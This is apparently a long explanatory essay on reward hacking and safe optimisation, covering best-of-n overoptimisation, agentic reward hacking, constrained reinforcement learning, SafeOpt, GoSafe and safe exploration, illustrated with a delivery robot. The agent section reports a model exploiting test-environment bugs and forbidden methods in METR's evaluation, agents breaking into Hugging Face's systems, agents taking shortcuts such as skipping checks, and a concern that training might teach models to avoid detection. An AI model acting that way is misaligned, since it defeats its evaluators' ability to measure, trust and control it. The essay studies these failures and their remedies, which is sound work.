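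One remedy is to penalise unusual answers. A second network learns to predict part of the reward model's internal output on typical answers. When its prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike any the reward model can judge. With a penalty for this error, accuracy when choosing from 512 answers was 81.1 per cent on the mathematics problems and 11.0 per cent on the reasoning tasks. Using the penalty alone gave 22.1 per cent on the reasoning tasks, which suggests that the reward model's highest ratings there were mostly misleading.

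Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as n, the number of answers compared, grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An operator who has seen it rise and then fall can therefore stop, because comparing more answers won't raise it again. Finding the turning point requires true scores for at least a sample of answers, and nobody can supply those for a criterion that nobody has thought of. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead judge best-of-n by how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one. They find that it is still open to reward hacking, and propose a variant that provably removes this problem in their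 setting.

More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that in a simple model of the problem, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, extra searching can't raise this ceiling and only adds risk. In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew in line with √(ln M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase in data. A curve in ln M fits the smallest proxy nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fits badly.

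As in the selection arithmetic, a scoring error that is rare in the model's ordinary answers can become common among those selected by best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this effect amplification. But best-of-n can't produce an answer the model would never write, so it can't test what happens when a system gains a new ability.

### Agents that can use tools

Current AI agents can run programs, edit files and search the web. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) treats such tools as an expansion of the action space. It describes subtle new forms of reward hacking that arise because an agent can now influence the information that determines its reward.

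METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 while trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software, and the time-horizon estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

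| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Whether the score includes the criterion "solve the task as intended" affects the estimate more here than most differences between models would. METR considers none of the figures robust and judges from other evidence that the model is not far ahead of its competitors.

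The test didn't include a comparison in which the same model had fewer tools, so it can't show how much of the cheating came from the tools. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says that the review did not change its conclusions. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, since monitoring that catches this would probably catch worse tendencies. It might worry more about a later model that seemed better behaved, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

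Evaluators can also be wrong about which actions an agent can take. OpenAI reported that its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on tests they can see with their results on hidden ones. Stronger models have a smaller gap between the two, though never zero. This is probably because a sound program also passes the visible tests, so skill serves both aims. When merging onto a highway, the aims conflict, because merging smoothly lowers the average speed. Capability is therefore a poor substitute for action-space size in an experiment, because more capable agents may cheat either more or less than weaker ones.

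*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, though it takes actions away. It gave 13 models realistic tasks with several steps, in which an agent could do the work honestly or take a shortcut such as skipping a check. Training had a large effect even when the tools were identical. Of two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training, the one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning took shortcuts in 13.9 per cent of runs, compared with 0.6 per cent for the other.

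Thaman then hardened the environment, for instance by removing access to files that the tasks didn't require. The rate of shortcuts fell by 5.7 percentage points (87.7 per cent in relative terms), which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The agents completed just as many tasks as before. One agent that had copied its answer from an accessible file solved the problem properly once the file was gone.

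This is encouraging for anyone who controls what an agent can access, but the benchmark's designer knew where the shortcuts were, and the benchmark counts only the types of shortcut its rules describe. Some models that took almost no shortcuts on the standard tasks took more on harder versions, so good behaviour on easy tasks is weak evidence of good behaviour on harder ones. Still, an engineer can remove whatever a task does not need without knowing how an agent might misuse it, and this may eliminate some shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

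## Optimising under safety limits that are known

In the easiest case, the operator knows the limit and how much harm each plan does. Per trip, the delivery robot saves 4 minutes on the main road with no near misses, or 10 minutes through the schoolyard with 0.5 near misses. Suppose the operator allows an average of 0.05 near misses per trip instead of zero.

### A price for near misses

The long way round saves no time and is no safer than the main road, so we can ignore it. If the robot crosses the schoolyard on a share p of its trips and takes the main road on the rest, it saves 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p minutes and has 0.5p near misses on average. The problem is to maximise 4 + 6p while keeping 0.5p at or below 0.05.

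The answer is easy to read off here, but larger problems need a general method. The usual one is the Lagrangian, which moves the limit into the score at a price:

L(p, λ) = 4 + 6p − λ(0.5p − 0.05)

The multiplier λ converts near misses into minutes. The Lagrangian L is the time a policy saves, minus λ minutes for each near miss above the limit or plus λ minutes for each one below it. For any non-negative λ, a policy within the limit therefore has an L at least as large as the time it saves, so no permitted policy can save more time than the highest value of L at that λ.

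Always crossing gives L = 10 − 0.45λ, and never crossing gives L = 4 + 0.05λ. The ceiling is the larger of the two. It falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 4.6 at λ = 12, then rises. No permitted policy can therefore save more than 4.6 minutes. Crossing on one trip in ten saves 4.6 minutes, so it is optimal.

For a constrained Markov decision process, the same calculation is

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

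The multiplier is also the rate at which raising the limit saves time. Raising the limit by 0.01 near misses per trip would save another 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 minutes. If the limit were 0.6, the robot could cross on every trip without reaching it, and the multiplier would be zero.

### What the optimum does with the allowance

The optimal policy uses the harmful plan, as it did under the earlier limit of 0.1 near misses. It causes about five near misses over 100 trips.

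An operator who rejects this can forbid random choices. The best permitted policy is then to take the main road every time, which saves 4 minutes. Junges and colleagues note that random strategies can beat deterministic ones. Here the random strategy saves only 0.6 minutes more per trip, and it accounts for all the near misses.

The optimum is also exactly at the limit, because any unused allowance could be used to save more time. This leaves no room for error. If the true rate in the schoolyard is 1.0 near misses per crossing instead of 0.5, the same policy causes 0.1 per trip, twice the limit. If the operator had kept to the main road, an error about the schoolyard would have made no difference.

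Trained policies also tend to incur as much cost as their limit allows. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compared methods for training simulated robots with a cost limit of zero and with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the looser limit made the policies much less safe and hardly raised their rewards.

### Penalty or constraint

No fixed penalty makes crossing on one trip in ten the unique best choice. At a penalty of exactly 12 minutes per near miss, the two routes tie and every mixture of them scores the same, so the proportion has to be set using the limit itself.

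When the open gate made the schoolyard route faster, the operator had to revise the penalty. A constrained optimiser raises the penalty automatically, from 12 to 32 minutes, and still routes one trip in ten through the schoolyard.

A penalty is better when the operator would accept more of an undesirable effect, such as fuel use or tyre wear, for a large enough gain. A constraint is better when someone can say how much harm is tolerable but not how many minutes it is worth.

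### Which kind of limit

The operator must also decide what the limit applies to. The table shows how often the robot may cross under three kinds of limit, for two patterns of near misses that both average 0.5 per crossing.

| Limit | One near miss on every second crossing | Five on every tenth crossing |
|---|---|---|
| An average of at most 0.05 near misses per trip | 10% of trips | 10% of trips |
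| At most a 5% chance that a trip includes a near miss | 10% of trips | 50% of trips |
| No near miss on any trip | Never | Never |

A limit on the average suits harms that add up and that the operator can absorb, such as wear on the wheels. A limit on probability suits harms where the first event does nearly all the damage, such as breaking a fragile parcel. It suits near misses poorly, because in the second column it permits an average of 0.25 near misses per trip. An every-time limit suits deaths and serious injuries, but only where some useful policy can meet it.

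Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) point out in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* that when a robot has incomplete information, its plan can meet a safety limit on average even if one unlikely sensor reading would leave the robot in extreme danger. They instead require the probability of being safe to stay above a threshold at every step, after every reading the planner considers.

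### Training with a moving price

In large problems, nobody can calculate the right multiplier in advance, so engineers adjust it during training. After each round, the algorithm compares the policy's cost with the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price that rises when the cost is over budget and can fall when it is under.

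The delivery robot shows what can go wrong. Suppose η is 10, the price starts at zero, and in each round the robot adopts the best policy at the current price, taking the main road if there is a tie. It crosses the schoolyard on every trip while the price rises to 4.5, then 9, then 13.5. It then switches to the main road, and the price falls by 0.5 per round. When the price reaches 11.5, the robot crosses the schoolyard again for one round, which raises the price to 16. From then on, it crosses in one round out of every ten.

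Over many rounds, the robot averages exactly the limit of 0.05 near misses per trip, but it never learns a policy of crossing on one trip in ten. In each round, its policy causes either no near misses or ten times the permitted number, so an engineer who stops training at the wrong moment keeps the dangerous policy. Some analyses add up violations over the whole of training, which lets rounds below the limit offset rounds above it. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) calls this the cancellation effect.

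Neural networks change more gradually than this, but their level of unsafe behaviour still oscillates. One remedy, PID control, also takes into account the size of the current excess over the limit and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating disturbances and compensating for them. The problem is worse when a limit must hold separately in every state, because each state then needs its own Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to violations of the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports severe oscillation when a neural network learns these multipliers in the standard way, and adds a quadratic penalty to steady them.

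When the safety limit is zero, no policy can be below it, so the penalty weight can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues find that the result then depends heavily on the starting weight. If it is too low, the policy may be unsafe, and if it is too high, the policy may stay too cautious to do its task.

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) acknowledges that its Lagrangian algorithm doesn't ensure safety while it is learning, only once it converges. Lagrangian training therefore suits a simulator, where violations during training hurt nobody.

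### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced, is designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. Each update considers only policies close to the current one, because the estimates come from the current policy's data and are unreliable for very different behaviour. It picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. If there are none, it ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can.

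This recovery step can keep the method from finding the best safe policy. Suppose the robot's fastest route goes through a park, where one path is safe and another crosses a playground. An untrained robot enters the park on half its trips and then picks a path at random. With a limit of zero playground crossings, the method keeps adjusting the robot's behaviour to reduce crossings as fast as possible, partly by making it enter the park less often. Wagner and colleagues prove for a problem of this form that the method never makes the robot enter the park more often than at the start. The robot becomes safe, but it never earns more than half the available reward.

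Their own method requires only part of the largest possible cost reduction at each update (75 per cent in the main experiments). This leaves the rest of the update for increasing reward or learning to choose the safe path. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost and the best reward available at that cost, if the problem is finite and a zero-cost policy exists.

Constrained policy optimisation makes most sense when the policies used during training also matter. Lagrangian training is simpler to add to an existing system.

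### How often current methods exceed their limits

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on eight simulated robot tasks, such as reaching targets among hazards or walking under a low ceiling. Each task had three levels of difficulty and a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table shows the number of tasks on which the final policies met this limit.

| Method | How it handles the limit | Easy | Medium | Hard |
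|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a price after each round | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the price with PID control | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| FOCOPS | Limits cost within small policy changes | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 6 | 5 | 3 |
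| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The methods failed in 57 of the 168 cases, or about a third. The simple penalty did well on the easy tasks but failed on most of the hard ones, as one would expect of a penalty that doesn't adjust. PPOLag, the plain Lagrangian method, failed only once, but it was the best-scoring safe method on just two of the 24 tasks.

Even these results make the methods look somewhat safer than they are. A method that ignored costs altogether met the limit on two of the easy tasks, so meeting it there shows little. Results for the final policies also leave out violations during training. On one walking task, three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked exceeded the limit during training, although all four met it at the end. For P3O, the average excess over the whole run was larger than the limit itself. PID control did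 reduce violations during training compared with the plain Lagrangian method.

A policy also counts as safe in the table if its average cost is below 25, even if some episodes go far above. Wagner and colleagues applied a stricter test. They set the limit to zero and counted the episodes without a single violation. These are the results for five of the methods on a task where a robot has to reach goals among hazards:

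| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward, counting unsafe episodes as zero |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |
| Wagner and colleagues' method | 68% | 1.6 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO, a variant of it | 88% | −2.2 |

The two safest methods failed at the task. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that robots in these environments earn reward by approaching the goal and lose it by moving away. On the four goal-reaching and object-pushing tasks, no method kept more than 93 per cent of episodes free of violations. Wagner and colleagues recommend further safeguards when such a policy is in use, and anyone with a strict safety limit would be unwise to rely on training alone.

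### Removing dangerous actions

An engineer who has a model of what actions do can instead remove the dangerous ones. In pathfinding, this means deleting a road. In other problems, an action may be dangerous only in combination with another.

Junges and colleagues give an example with a limit of 0.3 on the probability of reaching a bad state. The system makes two choices, first between a and b and then between c and d. Choosing a and then c leads to the bad state with probability 0.36, while the other three combinations are within the limit. An engineer who approved every action that appears in a safe combination would approve all four actions, and the system could then choose a and c. Removing either a or c prevents this.

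The remaining set of choices is called permissive because it leaves several actions open, and any way of choosing among them is safe. A large set is hard to find because the number of dangerous combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the example of the robot avoiding the janitor on a five-by-five grid, a laptop took about 14 minutes to compute the first set, which contained the best safe strategy.

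A shield acts later, blocking a dangerous action just before the system takes it. This can waste time if the planner doesn't account for the shield. The delivery robot might head for the schoolyard, be stopped by the shield at the gate, and have to turn back, which takes longer than using the main road from the start. Training with the shield in place avoids this. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a safety filter can eventually reach the same performance as training directly under strict constraints.

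Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner removes actions during the search. It simulates many possible futures, which form a tree of actions and sensor readings, and values each action by the average result of the futures that follow it. When a simulated future becomes unsafe, the planner deletes the action that led there and subtracts its effect from every average above it in the tree. The remaining actions have been safe in every future simulated so far, so the planner can stop at any time and return one of them.

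A multiplier method offers no such assurance before it converges. In one test, a robot had to reach a target between a cliff and a pit while its exact position was uncertain. With only 15 simulated futures per decision, the multiplier method crashed in 16 of 70 trials and the pruning method in none. But pruning lowered the average reward from about −76 to −115, because the robot would not jump towards the target while its position was uncertain.

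In another test, a robot vacuum cleaner that simulated 1,000 futures per decision avoided the forbidden area in all 70 trials with either method. But with the multiplier method, it moved as far from that area as it could and never reached its goal. The search had tried dangerous actions near the forbidden area, and their bad results lowered the value of being anywhere near it, even though the robot would never have chosen those actions. Pruning removes those results from the averages.

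The guarantee covers only the futures the planner has simulated with its own model. Zero crashes in 70 trials is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 4 per cent. Still, pruning is the safer choice when a reliable model is available and the system has to act before a search can converge. Without such a model, an engineer has to rely on training in a simulator and testing the result.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

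Testing can also cause errors, because a policy that breaks a limit can pass by luck. Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies that cross the schoolyard on 12 per cent of trips. Each has a true rate of 0.06 near misses per trip, over the limit of 0.05. The engineer simulates 1,000 trips with each policy and rejects it if there are more than 50 near misses. If no trip has more than one near miss, each policy has about a 10 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 88 per cent.

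The engineer may also have policies that respect the limit, crossing on 8 per cent of trips. These save 4.48 minutes per trip, while the unsafe ones save 4.72, so the fastest policy that passed the test is usually an unsafe one whose crossing rate the test underestimated.

Training can produce the same bias without deliberate comparison, because an optimiser moves towards behaviour whose cost it underestimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) measures the bias by comparing a policy's predicted cost with its actual average cost over 1,000 episodes. Adding a cost to correct the underestimate improved compliance and performance.

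For a test, the engineer can set a margin by requiring that

observed rate ≤ d − z√(d(1 − d)/n)

where n is the number of trips and z depends on how many policies are competing. For a single policy, z = 1.64 gives a policy exactly on the limit about a 5 per cent chance of passing. With 1,000 trips, this allows 38 near misses instead of 50. For 20 policies, the engineer can divide the 5 per cent equally among them, which raises z to 2.81 and allows only 30. With 10,000 trips per policy, the margin shrinks to about a third of its size, and the highest acceptable rate rises from about 0.031 to 0.044.

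The engineer can also choose a policy first and then test it alone on 1,000 new trips, using the single-policy threshold of 38. Luck in the earlier results doesn't carry over to the new trips. But if the policy fails and the engineer tests another, the threshold must again account for the number of attempts.

The multiplier can be used to calculate how much performance is lost by adding a safety margin. If the robot aims for 0.03 near misses per trip instead of 0.05, each trip takes 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 minutes longer, or about 14 seconds. The loss can be larger elsewhere. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit for the Lagrangian method from 25 to 15, the reward fell by much more than it rose when they raised the limit to 35.

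These margins allow only for random error. If the simulator uses a rate of 0.5 near misses per crossing and the true rate is 1.0, simulating more trips makes the wrong estimate more precise. An operator who suspects an error of this size can plan for a rate of 1.0 and cross on one trip in 20, which still saves 4.3 minutes on average. To find out the true rate, the operator needs evidence from the schoolyard itself.

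## Finding an unknown safety limit by cautious trial

It is better to measure something that gets worse before anyone is in danger, such as the distance the robot keeps from the nearest person, than to count near misses in the schoolyard, which would mean causing some. The operator can then begin with a safe setting, change it in small steps and stop before the limit.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 metre from people on a shared path. At 20 km/h it keeps a margin of 3 metres. Nobody has tried a higher speed, but the engineers believe that the margin falls by at most 0.5 metres for each extra km/h. They can therefore certify every speed up to

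tested speed + (measured margin − 1) / 0.5

which is 24 km/h. If the robot then keeps 2.5 metres at 24, the same formula certifies speeds up to 27.

| Speed tested (km/h) | Margin measured (m) | Certified up to (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 24 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 27 | 1.6 | 28.2 |
| 28.2 | 1.1 | 28.4 |

The steps get shorter near the limit, and the robot never tries a speed that earlier readings have not certified.

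The procedure assumes that the figure of 0.5 holds at speeds nobody has tried. If the margin actually falls by 0.8 metres per km/h, the margin at 24 km/h may already be 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.2 metres, in which case the robot hits someone on its first trial. With the correct bound of 0.8, the procedure would have certified speeds only up to 22.5 km/h. With a very cautious bound of 2, it would certify speeds only up to 21 km/h, and the robot would need many more trials to reach a useful speed.

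### SafeOpt, step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt, which can handle noisy readings and several settings at once. The original SafeOpt uses one function as both the score and the safety measure. For example, a patient's response to a treatment should be as high as possible and must never fall below a threshold. Later versions model the score and each safety measure separately, which the robot needs because its score is speed and its safety measure is the margin.

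SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is known to be safe. Without one, there is nowhere to begin.

It then builds a model called a Gaussian process, which predicts the value at an untried setting from readings at similar settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose that, before any trial, the margin at each speed has a standard deviation of 1 metre in the model. If the margins at 20 and 21 km/h have a correlation of 0.9, an exact reading at 20 reduces the standard deviation at 21 to √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 metres. At 24, where the correlation might be only 0.5, the same reading reduces it to 0.87 metres.

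SafeOpt uses the model to compute a confidence interval for each setting x, with a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x). After each trial it keeps only the overlap between the new interval and the old one, so the intervals never get wider.

The safe set contains every setting x′ for which some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two settings, L is the most that the value can change per unit of distance, and h is the safety threshold. This is the speed calculation with a lower bound in place of the reading. If the robot's sensor can be wrong by 0.2 metres, a reading of 2.5 at 24 km/h counts as 2.3, and the certified limit is 26.6 km/h instead of 27.

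SafeOpt looks for two kinds of candidate within the safe set. The first is a setting that may have the best score, because the upper bound on its score is at least as high as every other setting's lower bound. The second is a setting that may enlarge the safe set, because a reading as high as its upper bound would certify at least one new setting as safe. For example, if the upper bound on the margin at 24 km/h is 4 metres, a reading of 4 metres would certify speeds up to 30 km/h, so 24 km/h is worth testing.

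SafeOpt tests the candidate with the widest interval. It stops when no candidate's interval is wider than a chosen tolerance, ε, and returns the setting with the highest lower bound on its score.

Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always tests the certified setting with the highest possible score. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

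### What SafeOpt guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tests is safe and the setting it returns after enough trials is within ε of the best reachable one. The user chooses the failure probability δ. A setting is reachable if a series of certified steps leads to it from the start, so the best reachable setting may be worse than the best safe one.

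The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, that L is correct, that the sensor's errors are bounded and average zero, and that the list of settings is finite. It also needs an upper bound, B, on the function's norm, which is larger for functions with bigger and sharper changes.

In one test, SafeOpt recommended films from a database of real ratings and had to avoid any that the user had rated below the overall average. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, its first four recommendations were all safe. An ordinary optimiser's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was one the user had rated below the average. SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations for some users, but very rarely.

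Another test used recorded muscle responses to 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. Bad electrode settings are often painful, so Sui and colleagues required the muscle response to stay above a threshold. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable settings, while the ordinary optimiser soon fell below the threshold. But muscle response is only a stand-in for pain, so SafeOpt would classify a severely painful setting as safe if the muscle response was strong.

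### Where the smoothness bound comes from

The norm bound B is the hardest assumption to meet, because it affects the width of every confidence interval and engineers can rarely know it. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that setting it too high makes the search overly cautious, while setting it too low may make the search unsafe.

Even with a correct bound, the original formula is difficult to use. It sets the interval at √β standard deviations either side of the prediction, where

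β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)

Here t is the trial number and γ measures how much the readings can reveal about the function. With B = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the interval at the tenth trial extends about 211 standard deviations in each direction, so the robot would stay at its starting speed. A formula from 2017 gives about 4 standard deviations in a comparable case.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb and so lost its guarantee. They show how to use newer formulas instead, but these still require the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure such methods are safe in practice while their safety depends on a bound on that norm. It cites experiments in which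 an invalid bound led to significant safety violations.

One response is to estimate the norm from the readings, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that does this. The estimate has to err on the high side, because a curve fitted to the readings has a smaller norm than the true function. Such proofs still need some assumption about untried settings, because no number of readings below 24 km/h can rule out a sudden loss of grip at 25 km/h.

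Fiedler and colleagues propose a method whose safety depends only on L and a bound on the sensor's error, as in the speed example. L is also hard to estimate from data, but an engineer can sometimes work it out from physics. For example, at 20 km/h, a robot that brakes at 4 m/s² needs another 0.39 metres to stop for each extra km/h. At 30 km/h it needs another 0.58 metres, so a bound of 0.5 would be correct at 20 km/h but too low at 30 km/h. The engineer has to choose an L that holds at every speed the robot might try.

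### Reaching safe settings beyond a gap

Suppose the robot wobbles between 29 and 31 km/h, which cuts its margin below 1 metre, but runs steadily again at 32 km/h. SafeOpt never reaches 32 km/h, because certifying that speed from 28.4 km/h would require a margin of 2.8 metres at 28.4 km/h, where the robot has only about 1 metre.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get round this by interrupting trials that start to go wrong. Their method, GoSafe, works in three stages:

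1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state.
2. It varies the starting state as well, to learn which controllers keep the robot safe from which states.
3. It tries controllers outside the safe set, but watches the robot's state. If the robot comes to the edge of the states from which a safe backup is known, GoSafe switches to that backup.

In the example, the robot could accelerate towards 32 km/h and brake if the wobble became too large. If the robot passed through the bad speeds before the wobble built up, the trial would reveal a new safe region, which GoSafe would explore with SafeOpt. If GoSafe had to stop the trial, it could try again later, once it knew of more states with a safe backup.

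GoSafe has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt. It also finds the best safe controller overall, provided that controller keeps the robot in states where a backup is available.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm that must keep moving to balance it. The pole never fell in any of several runs, and GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. A rival method that allows failures found a similar controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but the pole fell 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second. GoSafe used 120 trials in its first two stages alone. The faster method might be sensible on a laboratory bench, where someone can pick the pole up again, but the extra trials are clearly worth it when children are nearby.

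A robot has to switch to its backup before it reaches the edge of the safe states, because it keeps moving between readings. The pendulum's controller received 50 readings a second, and at that rate a robot moving at 28 km/h travels about 16 centimetres between readings.

### Being able to return

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, but a robot exploring a building or landscape starts each move where the last one ended. A move that is harmless in itself can still strand the robot, for example if it rolls down a kerb that it can't climb back up.

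*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires that an exploring agent be able to return. If someone recalls it at a random time, it must have a policy that returns it to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, given what it knows about the world. The paper also shows that three simpler rules don't work.

A list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because risk depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. If an action has a 10 per cent chance of stranding the agent, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of being able to return after taking it once, but only a 35 per cent chance after taking it ten times.

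Knowing that some way back exists is also not enough. Suppose a robot can enter a courtyard with two exits, one leading home and the other to a pit, but cannot tell them apart. A safe route exists, but the robot has only a 50 per cent chance of choosing it.

The agent also cannot plan with an average of the possible worlds. Suppose the way home is through a gate that is either unlocked or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average world, each push opens the gate with probability one half, so at least one of ten pushes will almost certainly succeed. In reality, if the first push fails, the gate is locked and all the other pushes will fail too.

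Enforcing the requirement exactly is computationally hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also quickly solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A single return policy has to work in enough of the possible worlds, but a choice that helps in one world may strand the agent in another. Thirty yes-or-no choices already give about a billion combinations.

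Their solution is a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the average world but subtracts a penalty for each move whose result is uncertain. For the gate, this puts the chance of return at zero, although the true chance is 50 per cent. The method is therefore safe but may reject useful moves. Moldovan and Abbeel found that the penalty was twice as large as necessary in a problem of this kind, and halving it gives exactly 50 per cent for the gate.

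A simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

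The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore helped exploration, although too much slowed it down. Lowering the safety requirement from 98 to 70 per cent gave nearly five times as much information, but allowed 15 times the risk of losing the rover.

Being able to return protects the explorer but not the people it meets. The delivery robot can frighten a child and still get back to the depot, so it also needs a limit on the margin. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows several such requirements at once.

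### ActSafe

SafeOpt and similar algorithms work best when a controller has only a few adjustable numbers. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) targets larger problems with an algorithm, ActSafe, that learns how the world responds to actions. The algorithm is given the reward and cost of each state and action, but not which states its actions lead to.

ActSafe keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and allows a policy only if its expected cost is within the limit under every model. For example, if three plausible models predict 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 near misses per trip and the limit is 0.05, ActSafe rejects the policy. Among the policies it allows, it first chooses those whose results are most uncertain, because trying them provides the most information and so enlarges the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward.

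The theorem is similar to SafeOpt's. It assumes a safe starting policy and a known smoothness bound. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and the final policy is close to the best reachable one. The actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit, because the theorem limits only the expected cost.

In simulated pendulum and cart-balancing tasks with Gaussian-process models, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the models' average prediction incurred safety costs but earned more reward.

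For robots that see through a camera, As and colleagues replaced ActSafe's Gaussian process with several neural networks and used how much their predictions differed to measure uncertainty. ActSafe broke the limit much less than three other methods, including constrained policy optimisation, though one of the three earned slightly more reward.

However, all the methods began with 200,000 steps of practice in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. According to As and colleagues, this was under 5 per cent of the data and could take place under supervision. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, it would still mean about five and a half hours of driving with no assurance of safety. That would be suitable in a simulator or an empty car park, but not in a schoolyard.

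### Checking where a policy can lead

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) avoids the smoothness bound by measuring how wrong its model's predictions are. It uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a margin for new predictions. With 999 past errors and a target of 90 per cent, for instance, the margin is the 900th smallest error. A new error falls within this margin at least 90 per cent of the time if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones.

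Starting from a given state, the method predicts the system's state at each later step and draws a region of this width around it. If no region touches an unsafe state, that start passes. The probability that a whole run is safe is then at least

(share of starts that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

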